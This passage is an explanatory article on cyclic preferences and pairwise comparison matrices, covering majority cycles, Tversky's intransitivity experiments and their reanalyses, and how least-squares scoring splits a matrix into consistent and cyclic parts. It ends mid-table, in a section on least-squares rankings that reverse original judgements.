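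Doubling a whole-number matrix makes all its entries even, so Debord's theorem applies to any such matrix once it is doubled. We therefore can't tell from a table of margins whether individual voters had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, criticise psychologists who overlook this. With more than three options, the majority choices of a sample can match a cyclic theory of individual behaviour perfectly even if no participant behaved as the theory predicts.

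Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that voting rules other than majority voting have the same problem. Suppose there are three or more options, and a rule decides each pair using only the voters' rankings of that pair and respects unanimous preferences. The rule must then either follow a single voter on every pair or sometimes fail to produce a ranking. Saari attributes this to deciding the pairs separately, which discards information about how each pair fits in with the other options.

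### How often majorities cycle

The usual theoretical benchmark is an electorate in which every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The figure rises to 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

The limit comes from how the margins move together. Take A's margin over B and B's margin over C. A voter contributes the same sign to both only by ranking B in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the correlation between the margins is $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$. The same holds for the other two pairs of margins around the loop. In a large electorate the margins are approximately normally distributed, and the probability that three such margins are all positive is

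$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\left(-\frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.044.$$

Doubling this to include the reverse cycle gives 8.8%. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%, so cycles are about two thirds less common when every voter has a ranking. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) uses the same kind of approximation for any number of options and finds that more cyclic tables of margins are less likely.

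Extra options make it harder for one of them to beat all the others. With many random voters, the probability that no option does so is:

| Options | No option beats every other |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

With four or more options, a cycle is more likely than the lack of an option that beats all the others, since one option can beat the rest while those below it form a cycle. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a 1981 theorem by Colin Bell that, with enough options, a random electorate almost certainly has a majority cycle through all of them.

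Real voters don't choose rankings at random. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman showed in 2003 that, for three options, random rankings are close to the worst case for cycles. Any departure from equal probabilities makes cycles rarer in large electorates, unless the departure favours a cycle. In politics, preferences often depart from randomness in a way that makes cycles rarer. For example, if all voters judge three candidates by their distance along a single line from left to right, nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so majority preferences can't form a cycle. Condorcet's example breaks this condition because each option is somebody's last choice.

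*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers the largest collection among these sources, with 7,582 "elections" in 25 datasets. Most are sports competitions, music charts and similar rankings rather than political contests. In 86% of them, one option beats all the others, and in another 8%, some option ties with at least one rival but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. The proportion with such a cycle varies greatly between datasets. Among rankings of cities, only 37% have an option that beats all the others, another 28% have one that is unbeaten but tied, and the remaining 35% have a cycle. These counts miss any cycle among the other options when one option is unbeaten.

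Cycles seem to be much rarer in large political elections than the random benchmark suggests. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, collected 265 elections from earlier studies and found the paradox in 25 of them, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune examined more than 180 American elections with ranked ballots from 2004 to 2022 and found one in which no candidate would have beaten every rival, the 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat.

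### A majority of criteria

A single judge can reproduce Condorcet's example by comparing options on several criteria and choosing whichever is better on most of them. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this with 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. Partner A was very intelligent, plain and well off; B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on intelligence; B, C, A on looks; and C, A, B on wealth.

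Of the 62 students, 39 chose A over B, 57 chose B over C and 33 chose C over A, so the group's majority preferences formed a cycle. Seventeen students also had this cycle in their own answers, and none had the reverse cycle. We would expect this pattern if some of them were counting criteria.

But the totals alone don't establish it. Anyone with a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 62 people with rankings could make at most 124 of these choices. The students made 129, and chance could easily account for the extra five if their preferences shifted a little between questions. The 17 individual cycles would then come from students who used different rankings for different questions.

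Counting criteria is an extreme case of a more general way to choose. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, considers people who compare two options one criterion at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add up the results. They prefer $x$ to $y$ if

$$\sum_k \phi_k\big(u_k(x) - u_k(y)\big) > 0,$$

where $u_k(x)$ is the value of $x$ on criterion $k$. The function $\phi_k$ determines how much a difference on that criterion counts. It is increasing and continuous, and it treats gains and losses symmetrically. If every $\phi_k$ is a straight line, the sum is a difference between two total scores and no cycle can occur. Replacing each difference by its sign gives the majority of criteria.

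Between these extremes, cycles are hard to avoid. Suppose A has values 2, 1 and 0 on three criteria, B has 0, 2 and 1, and C has 1, 0 and 2. Each option's values add up to 3. A is 2 better than B on one criterion and 1 worse on each of the others. Someone for whom large differences count less than proportionally, for instance by their square roots, compares an advantage of 1.41 for A with a total disadvantage of 2, and prefers B. The same person also prefers C to B and A to C, which makes a cycle. For someone who squares the differences, A has an advantage of 4 over B and a total disadvantage of 2, and the cycle runs the other way.

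Tversky proved that, with three or more criteria, the rule avoids cycles among all possible options only if every $\phi_k$ is linear. Someone who doesn't weigh differences exactly in proportion to their size therefore has cyclic preferences over some set of options, although those options may never come up together. With two criteria, the functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from the unit of measurement.

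Cycles can also arise when the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. In an example from Saari, a company choosing a site for a factory prefers Boston to Chicago and Chicago to Atlanta because of taxes and available land, but compares Atlanta with Boston by ease of parking and prefers Atlanta. Each comparison may be sensible, but together they form a cycle. *Tournaments, transitivity and pairwise comparison matrices* reports general agreement that intransitive judgements are a particular risk when people compare more than five items on several criteria.

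### Tversky's gambles

Tversky also tried to produce cycles in the laboratory, using a rule that ignores small differences. An employer might hire the more intelligent of two applicants, but treat a gap of 3 IQ points or less as unreliable and hire the more experienced one instead. If each applicant in a series is slightly brighter and less experienced than the one before, the employer prefers the earlier applicant in every neighbouring pair, but prefers the last applicant to the first if their IQs differ by more than 3 points.

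In the experiment, the options were five gambles, each with one prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked clearly different in prize but almost the same in probability. Tversky expected some people to choose by prize between neighbours and by probability between gambles further apart. He gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the 8 who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

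The first participant chose the row gamble over the column gamble in these proportions:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **b** | 0.25 | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| **c** | 0.30 | 0.15 | – | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **d** | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | 0.85 |
| **e** | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | – |

If a proportion above one half counts as a win, each gamble beats exactly two others. The formula based on win counts then gives five circular triads, the maximum for five items.

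Six of the eight participants had cyclic majorities of this kind, all in the predicted direction. For five of them, the violations were statistically significant under Tversky's test. One participant described choosing the higher prize when gambles were close together and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

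Tversky selected participants who already leaned towards the pattern, so the experiment shows that some people can have it, but not how common it is. Cycles were less common when he changed the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps in prizes.

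A second experiment replaced the gambles with college applicants, whom the students compared on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again used a preliminary session to select participants, this time 15 out of 36, and adjusted the applicants' profiles to each student's apparent threshold. In the students' choices, 30.7% of triads were circular. The best-fitting model without underlying cycles predicted 19.9%, and the model that ignores small differences predicted 30.2%.

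### One person with several rankings

Tversky treated a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this takes a majority vote among one person's choices on different occasions, so it can produce a cycle like the one in Condorcet's example. They imagine an academic who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. Over three teaching days, the places rank from nearest to farthest as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. She chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, yet she has a clear ranking on every occasion.

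Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether the choices could come from a person whose ranking varies. Since no ranking contains all three preferences in a cycle, the probabilities of choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$ can add up to at most 2. Writing $P_{xy}$ for the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, this is the same as

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

For up to five options, a varying ranking can explain the choice probabilities exactly when all these *triangle inequalities* hold. The academic passes because her probabilities add up to 2. Another person might choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the person fails the test because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is more than 1.

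Tversky's first participant also narrowly fails. This person chose a over c 14 times, c over e 12 times and e over a 17 times, for a total of 43. A person whose rankings vary would average at most 40, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a single triad.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 sets of choices made by groups of people. Only 12 broke any of the inequalities, and only 4 did so by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance would produce. They also reanalysed experiments on individuals, including Tversky's, and concluded that the evidence was generally consistent with transitive preferences. An earlier reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had found an error in Tversky's significance test. Once they corrected it, only one participant's violation remained significant, even by Tversky's own definition of preference.

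In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models using Bayesian methods and found support for Tversky's conclusions. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that the comparison left out models in which a person's ranking varies. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to an analysis that didn't allow participants to have different true preference orders. *Risky decision making* adds that people may have a mixture of true preferences and also make mistakes. It considers the older evidence for cycles indecisive because transitive models could also explain it.

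Passing the test doesn't prove that someone has a ranking at every moment. A person who had one cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and satisfy all the inequalities. The results show that varying rankings can explain most of the data, but they don't rule out cyclic preferences.

Some newer experiments do find cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła discovered. Three lotteries of this kind might each have three equally likely prizes:

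| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the lotteries are drawn independently, A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the higher prize will therefore choose in a cycle without making a mistake or changing their mind. The average prizes are equal, so the cycle comes, as in an election, from counting wins and ignoring their sizes. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice among such lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on variable but transitive preferences.

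Why people violate transitivity is still an open question, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares rival explanations. For pairwise comparison matrices, the practical difficulty is that a judge usually answers each question only once. A judge whose ranking changes during the session can fill in a cyclic matrix without ever holding a cyclic preference.

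### Cycles from random error

Even a judge with one fixed ranking will produce cycles by making mistakes. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the comparison between A and C is wrong, or if it is the only one that is right. The probability is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e),$$

which is 9% if the judge makes one mistake in ten, and reaches its maximum of 25% if the judge is guessing.

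Mistakes are more likely between items that are nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, captures this by making the odds of choosing one item over another equal to the ratio of their weights. If A is $r$ times as good as B, and B is $r$ times as good as C, the probability of a cycle is

$$\frac{2r^2}{(1+r)^2(1+r^2)}.$$

| Ratio between neighbours | Probability of a cycle |
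|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24.8% |
| 2 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

When the items differ by only 10%, a judge with a fixed ranking produces almost as many cycles as coin tosses would. Jiang and colleagues therefore expect cycles to be common among items ranked 27th, 28th and 29th, and rare among items ranked 4th, 60th and 100th.

Repeating the questions helps if the judge has a real preference. If a judge picks the better of two items 60% of the time, the majority of 21 answers picks it about 83% of the time. If the judge is indifferent, the majority is as random as a single answer. When a judge is indifferent among five items, about 88% of the resulting patterns contain a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues suspect that indifference affected Tversky's experiment, because he didn't let participants say that they had no preference and some of the gambles were very similar.

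The number of cycles also doesn't reliably indicate the number of mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 items in a perfect order. Reversing one preference between items two places apart creates a single circular triad, while reversing only the preference between the first and last items creates 100, because every item in between forms a circular triad with them.

The direction of the cycles is more informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around a loop multiply to 1 because each weight appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so a cycle and its reverse are equally likely. May found 17 cycles in one direction and none in the other, which is hard to explain by this kind of error alone, although students with different rankings could still produce this imbalance. We need many judges or repeated answers to see such an imbalance. With a single matrix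 and one answer per pair, we can distinguish error from a real cycle only by assuming how large the errors are, as statistical tests for a cyclic part do.

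## How does least squares turn a cyclic matrix into scores?

No scores for A, B, C and D have differences equal to the six margins in the election. To score the candidates anyway, we need a *consistencising step*, a procedure that replaces an inconsistent matrix with a consistent one. One of the most popular is least squares, which chooses the scores $s_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(X_{ij} - s_i + s_j\right)^2.$$

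Least squares chooses the scores that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between each judgement and the corresponding difference in scores. The method works on any matrix, cyclic or not, and for complete data it takes only addition and division.

### Averaging the rows

At the minimum, the derivative of the sum with respect to each score is zero. Only the comparisons involving item $i$ depend on $s_i$, so

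$$\sum_j \left(X_{ij} - s_i + s_j\right) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Adding a constant to every score changes none of the differences, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. The $s_j$ terms then cancel, which leaves

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j X_{ij}.$$

An item's score $s_i$ is the average of its row, including the zero on the diagonal. In terms of the original ratios, $e^{s_i}$ is the geometric mean of the row, the $n$th root of the product of its entries.

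For the judge who answered "twice", "three times" and "four times", the geometric means are 2 for A, 1.14 for B and 0.44 for C. The fitted ratios are 1.75 for A against B, 2.62 for B against C and 4.58 for A against C. The first two multiply to give the third, and each ratio differs from the judge's answer by the same factor, 1.14.

In the election, the row averages are:

| | A | B | C | D | Row sum | Score |
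|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 11 | −7 | 5 | 1.25 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1.75 |
| **C** | −11 | −5 | 0 | 9 | −7 | −1.75 |
| **D** | 7 | −3 | −9 | 0 | −5 | −1.25 |

The *least-squares ranking* is therefore B, A, D, C, even though A beat B and C beat D.

### Where the method comes from

Psychologists used least squares for paired comparisons long before decision analysts did. Thurstone's model converts the proportion of people who choose one item over another into a distance between the two, measured in standard deviations. Researchers then usually averaged these distances for each item. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that this gives a least-squares estimate of the items' positions, although Paul Horst had derived the solution in 1932. Gulliksen (1955), in *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete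 Data*, extended it to experiments with missing comparisons. The extension also helped with unanimous choices, which would otherwise correspond to an infinite distance.

For matrices of ratios, *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices* (2023) credits the method to several authors who wrote between 1976 and 1985. The most influential, Crawford and Williams, wrote *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices* (1985), a RAND Corporation report for the US Air Force. The report opens with the same example of an inconsistent judge.

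Crawford and Williams wanted to replace Saaty's eigenvector with the geometric mean. Saaty had argued that the eigenvector gives the right weights for a consistent matrix and changes only slightly when the judgements change slightly. They replied that many other vectors have both properties, including any single column of the matrix. They preferred the geometric mean because it also has a statistical justification. If each judgement is the true ratio multiplied by an independent random error, and the logarithms of these errors are normally distributed with equal variance, the geometric means are the maximum likelihood estimate.

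Later authors derived the same scores geometrically. Koczkodaj and Orlowski (1997), in *An Orthogonal Basis for Computing a Consistent Approximation*, treated log matrices as points in a Euclidean space. The consistent matrices form a subspace, and the least-squares solution is the closest point to $X$ in that subspace. Jiang and colleagues used ideas from vector calculus to treat preferences as flows along the edges of a graph. Their method, HodgeRank, also covers incomplete data. For a complete matrix with equal weights, it gives the row averages.

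### What happens to a single pair

The fitted difference between two items uses more than their direct comparison. Subtracting one row average from another gives

$$s_i - s_j = \frac{1}{n}\left[2X_{ij} + \sum_{k \ne i,j}\left(X_{ik} + X_{kj}\right)\right].$$

The direct comparison has a weight of $2/n$, and each two-step comparison through a third item has a weight of $1/n$. The direct comparison's share of the total weight therefore falls from half with four items to 4% with fifty.

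In the election, A beats B by 1. A leads C by 11 and C trails B by 5, so the comparison through C puts A ahead of B by 6. A trails D by 7 and D trails B by 3, so the comparison through D puts A behind B by 10. The fitted difference is (2 × 1 + 6 − 10)/4, or −0.5, so B finishes slightly ahead of A.

The weights make sense if the entries are true differences plus independent errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$. A two-step comparison contains two errors, so its variance is $2\sigma^2$ and it should get half the weight of a direct one. Combining all the routes reduces the variance of the fitted difference to $2\sigma^2/n$, which for ten items is one fifth of the variance of the direct judgement. This is a good argument for least squares if a careful judge made random mistakes. It doesn't apply if the cycle comes from majority voting or from a rule for weighing several criteria, because the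 deviations from any set of scores then aren't random errors.

Averaging over *spanning trees* gives the same scores. A spanning tree is a set of $n-1$ comparisons that links all the items and so determines a score for each. The judge's matrix has three spanning trees, which give ratios of 6, 4 and 4 for A to C. The geometric mean of these ratios is 4.58, which matches the fitted ratio. Csató and Bozóki report that this equivalence holds for every complete matrix, and *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) extends it to incomplete ones. Least squares therefore doesn't favour any particular chain of comparisons.

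### The cyclic part

Subtracting the fitted differences from $X$ leaves the *cyclic part*, $R$. For the election, the split is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 11 & -7 \\ -1 & 0 & 5 & 3 \\ -11 & -5 & 0 & 9 \\ 7 & -3 & -9 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 3 & 2.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 3.5 & 3 \\ -3 & -3.5 & 0 & -0.5 \\ -2.5 & -3 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 & 8 & -9.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 & 1.5 & 0 \\ -8 & -1.5 & 0 & 9.5 \\ 9.5 & 0 & -9.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

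Every row of $R$ adds up to zero, which is again the condition for the minimum. Each item's leads therefore balance its deficits, so we can build the whole matrix from loops. A loop of 8 through A, C, D and back to A, plus a loop of 1.5 through A, B, C, D and back to A, reproduces every entry. The choice of loops isn't unique, since a loop of 9.5 through A, C, D and back to A, plus a loop of 1.5 through A, B, C and back to A, gives the same matrix. Tran proves that loops of three items are always enough, even if they must all pass through one chosen item.

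The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives zero. In fact, $R$ is orthogonal to the differences of any scores $t$, because

$$\sum_{i<j} R_{ij}(t_i - t_j) = \sum_i t_i \sum_j R_{ij} = 0.$$

The squares therefore add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. The squared margins of the election total 286, of which the fitted differences account for 37 and the cyclic part for 249. Orthogonality also shows that the solution minimizes the total squared error. For any scores $t$, this error is 249 plus the squared distance between their differences and the fitted ones, so it equals 249 only if the two sets of differences are the same.

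Çarboğa, Koczkodaj and Yaylı (2026), in *Recursive Multilevel Decomposition of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, relate the cyclic part to the sums around the triads' loops. The squares of these loop sums add up to $n$ times the squared size of the cyclic part:

| Loop | Sum | Square |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, A | −5 | 25 |
| A, B, D, A | 11 | 121 |
| A, C, D, A | 27 | 729 |
| B, C, D, B | 11 | 121 |
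| **Total** | | **996 = 4 × 249** |

Nearly three quarters of the total comes from A, C and D. Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the loop sums for the triads that include that comparison, divided by $n$. B's win over D belongs to two inconsistent triads, but their loops pass through it in opposite directions, so their sums cancel and least squares reproduces the margin exactly.

Çarboğa and colleagues then split the cyclic part into layers by removing one item at a time. If we remove B first, the cyclic part of the matrix for the other three items is 243, almost as large as before. If we remove D first, it is 8.3. The layers depend on the order of removal, and the authors warn against using them to attribute the inconsistency to particular items.

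We can also reach the least-squares solution by repairing one triad at a time. The steps around the loop through A, C and D sum to 27, so we subtract 9 from each. A then leads both C and D by 2, and C and D tie. Each item loses 9 against one rival and gains 9 against another, so the row sums are still 5, 7, −7 and −5. *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015) describes how repeatedly repairing the worst triad in this way leads to the least-squares matrix without changing the geometric means. A judge who needs only the scores can therefore skip the repairs and average the original rows.

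### How much do the scores explain?

Jiang and colleagues define the *cyclicity ratio* as the share of the squared total that belongs to the cyclic part:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} R_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i<j} X_{ij}^2}.$$

For the election it is 249/286, or 87%. The scores explain only the remaining 13%.

Unlike the consistency ratio, the cyclicity ratio doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, because changing the base multiplies both sums by the same number. The two measures can disagree completely, as these three-item matrices show:

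| Judgements | Cyclicity ratio | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A twice B, B three times C, A four times C | 1.5% | 0.016 |
| A twice B, B three times C, A a quarter of C | 93% | 1.06 |
| Cycle of 1.1s | 100% | 0.008 |
| Ranking with three 9s | 11% | 0.48 |

The first two matrices have preferences of the same sizes and differ only in the direction of one preference. The cycle of 1.1s passes the consistency check because its preferences are tiny, but the scores account for none of them.

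To get a measure that does depend on size, we can divide the squared total of the cyclic part by the number of independent loops, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$. Crawford and Williams proposed this as an estimate of the error variance. *The geometric consistency index* formalises this measure and gives thresholds that can be used like Saaty's.

A high cyclicity ratio is also less alarming for a large matrix than for a small one. A consistent matrix has $n-1$ free numbers, and a cyclic part has $(n-1)(n-2)/2$. If the entries are pure noise with equal variance, the sum of their squares splits between the two parts in proportion to these counts on average, so the expected cyclic share is $(n-2)/n$. This is 50% for four items, so the election is much more cyclic than typical noise. For twenty items the expected share is 90%, and a ratio of 87% would be slightly less cyclic than typical noise.

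A matrix can have a cyclic part without containing any cycle of preferences. For example, the sign table of a strict ranking of four items has a cyclicity ratio of 17%, and the ratio approaches one third as the number of items grows.

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films from a large set of Netflix ratings. Average ratings of these films drifted over the years, so they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 when they used the proportions of customers who preferred each film, and 0.77 when they used differences in stars. (A third ratio in their table is above 1, which is impossible for a least-squares fit, so these figures need some caution.)

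They also compared the cyclic effects in the loops with the fitted score differences. *Witness* and *October Sky* had almost equal scores, and in two triads the cyclic effect on this pair was about four times as large as the difference in their scores. The order of the two films also depended on how the ratings were combined. The overall ratio wouldn't have shown which part of the ranking was doubtful.

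### Pure cycles end in a tie

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount $c$. Every row then contains one $c$ and one $-c$, so all three scores are zero. Magnot uses this example to show that a matrix without ties can become one in which every item is equally good.

No deterministic method that ignores the items' labels can rank these three strictly. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the win of A over B becomes a win of B over C, and so on around the loop, so the matrix doesn't change. A deterministic method must therefore return the same ranking as before. But if the method ignores labels, renaming the items must rename the ranking in the same way. If A was first, B must now be first, so the ranking has changed, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out B or C as the first item.

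To get a strict ranking, we therefore have to add something that isn't in the matrix, such as a coin toss, an alphabetical tie-break or another criterion. The argument applies whenever some renaming of the items leaves the matrix unchanged. For instance, if we add an item D that loses to A, B and C by equal margins, D comes last but the other three stay tied.

Least squares produces more ties than follow from this argument. It gives equal scores whenever every row sums to zero, as in the cyclic part of the election. Any renaming of the candidates changes that matrix, because A's lead of 8 over C occurs only once, so another method that ignores labels could still rank the four candidates.

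The extra ties arise because loops do not affect least-squares scores. Tran notes that the scores of a sum of two matrices are the sums of their scores. A loop by itself has scores of zero, so adding loops of any size to a matrix does not change its least-squares ranking. Because scores add in this way, scoring the average of several judges' matrices also gives the same result as averaging the judges' scores.

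### The Borda count

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in the eighteenth century that gives the same ranking. On each ballot, a candidate receives one point for every candidate ranked below. Suppose $m$ voters each rank all $n$ candidates without ties. If a ballot has $b$ candidates below $i$, it has $n-1-b$ above, so it adds $b - (n-1-b)$ to the row sum of $i$. Over all the ballots,

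$$\sum_j X_{ij} = 2B_i - m(n-1),$$

where $B_i$ is the candidate's total number of points. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the row sums and the Borda points give the same order.

With the 27 voters from the earlier construction, B has 44 points, A has 43, D has 38 and C has 37. An electorate of 33 voters with the same margins would give each candidate 9 more points, so B would still win by one point.

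The equivalence requires the sizes of the margins. If we keep only the signs, each row sum is the number of wins minus the number of losses, so A and B tie for first with two wins each, and C and D tie for last. The equivalence also requires complete ballots. When ballots are incomplete, as they nearly always are for film ratings, Jiang and colleagues regard least squares as a generalisation of the Borda count.

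### Missing comparisons and unequal weights

Row averages can mislead when comparisons are missing, because an item that happened to face weak opponents will look too good. Least squares corrects for this if we include only the comparisons that exist. Give each pair a weight $w_{ij}$, which is zero for a missing comparison and might otherwise be the number of people who compared the two items. Minimising

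$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(X_{ij} - s_i + s_j\right)^2$$

leads to one equation for each item:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j w_{ij}X_{ij}.$$

The matrix of coefficients on the left is the *graph Laplacian*. Its diagonal holds the total weight of each item's comparisons, and its off-diagonal entries are $-w_{ij}$. Rearranging the equation for item $i$ shows that $s_i$ is the weighted average, over the item's opponents $j$, of $s_j + X_{ij}$, the opponent's score plus the margin by which $i$ beat it.

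According to Csató and Bozóki, the solution is unique up to an additive constant exactly when the comparisons link all the items directly or indirectly. If two groups of tennis players never meet, adding the same amount to every score in one group doesn't change the fit, so we can't tell from the data how the groups compare.

The effect of missing comparisons can be dramatic. These are the results for the election when we leave some of them out:

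| Comparisons used | Ranking | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|
| All six | B, A, D, C | 87% |
| All except A against D | A, B, C, D | 29% |
| All except A against C and B against D | C, B, D, A | 78% |

In the second row, dropping one comparison changes the ranking to A, B, C, D. In the third row, dropping two different comparisons moves C from last place to first. Having fewer comparisons also means fewer opportunities for inconsistency. A spanning tree always has a cyclic share of zero because it contains no loop in which a contradiction could appear.

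Unequal weights can have similar effects even if no comparison is missing. If the comparison between A and D has less than about 81% of the weight of each other comparison, the ranking is again A, B, C, D. The weighted fit is easy to compute, but someone has to choose the weights. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* expresses this dependence on weights geometrically, since the closest consistent matrix depends on how we measure distance.

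When some comparisons are missing, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part in two. The *local* part consists of loops around triads whose three comparisons are all available. The *harmonic* part adds up to zero around every such triad but not around at least one longer loop. A complete matrix has no harmonic part. In the third row of the table, the remaining comparisons form a single loop through all four candidates, with margins of 1, 5, 9 and 7. No triad is complete, so the whole cyclic part is harmonic, and it equals the average margin, 5.5, at every step.

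The division affects how we read a long ranking. If the cyclic part is mostly local, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the broad order of the items but doubting the order of close neighbours. If the harmonic part is large, the contradiction may run through the whole ranking. They expect a large harmonic part to be rare in practice, since random sets of comparisons tend to have a harmonic part only when they are neither very sparse nor very dense. In the Netflix data, for example, the comparisons are very dense because only 0.22% of the pairs of films have no viewer in common, even though 99% of the possible ratings are missing.

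### When the two answers about a pair disagree

So far, $X_{ji}$ has always been $-X_{ij}$, but we can also fit scores to a matrix that isn't reciprocal. *Computing a consistent approximation to a generalized pairwise comparisons matrix* (Koczkodaj and Orlowski, 1999) gives an algorithm for such matrices that also starts by taking logarithms.

Write $x$ for the answer about $i$ against $j$, $y$ for the answer about $j$ against $i$, and $d$ for the difference $s_i - s_j$. The squared error for the pair is

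$$(x-d)^2 + (y+d)^2 = 2\left(d - \frac{x-y}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{(x+y)^2}{2}.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, so fitting both answers is equivalent to fitting the single value $(x-y)/2$. We can therefore replace each pair of answers with this value and then take row averages as before.

In Magnot's model, a shift in the judge's scale adds the same amount to both answers about a pair, so it cancels in $x-y$ and does not affect the estimated scores.

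Magnot also gives a four-item example in which the true scores are 0.15, 0.05, 0 and −0.20. After Magnot adds noise to the twelve answers and averages the two answers for each pair of items, item 2 beats item 1, item 3 beats item 2, and item 1 beats item 3. The row averages are 0.005, 0.0175, 0.020 and −0.0425. Least squares thus resolves the cycle and ranks the items 3, 2, 1, 4, which reverses the true order of the top three.

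## Does the least-squares ranking respect the original judgements?

In the election, the least-squares ranking B, A, D, C contradicts three of the six margins. A beat B by 1, D beat A by 7, and C beat D by 9, the second-largest margin in the table. Because the margins contain cycles, every strict ranking contradicts at least one margin. But least squares can also reverse a judgement when some strict ranking agrees with all the judgements.

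### Reversals without a cycle

In *On Strict Ranking by Pairwise Comparisons*, Magnot gives two examples with three items. In the first, the log entries are $X_{12} = 1$, $X_{13} = 3$ and $X_{23} = -1$. Item 1 beats both others and item 3 beats item 2, so the ranking 1, 3, 2 agrees with every judgement. The row sums are 4, −2 and −2, so least squares ties items 2 and 3, with fitted differences of 2, 2 and 0.

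(The published paper and Magnot's preprint both print a different fitted matrix, in which item 1 ties with each of the others but item 3 beats item 2. No scores could produce that matrix. The conclusion that least squares can turn a strict ranking into a tie is still correct.)

In the second example, the entries are 1, −9 and −4, which fit the ranking 3, 1, 2. The row sums are −8, −5 and 13, and the fitted differences are −1, −7 and −6. The least-squares ranking is therefore 3, 2, 1, which reverses the original judgement between items 1 and 2.

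Both results come from the weight of indirect comparisons. With three items, the fitted difference is a third of the sum of twice the direct comparison and the comparison through the remaining item:

| Pair | Direct comparison | Through the remaining item | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
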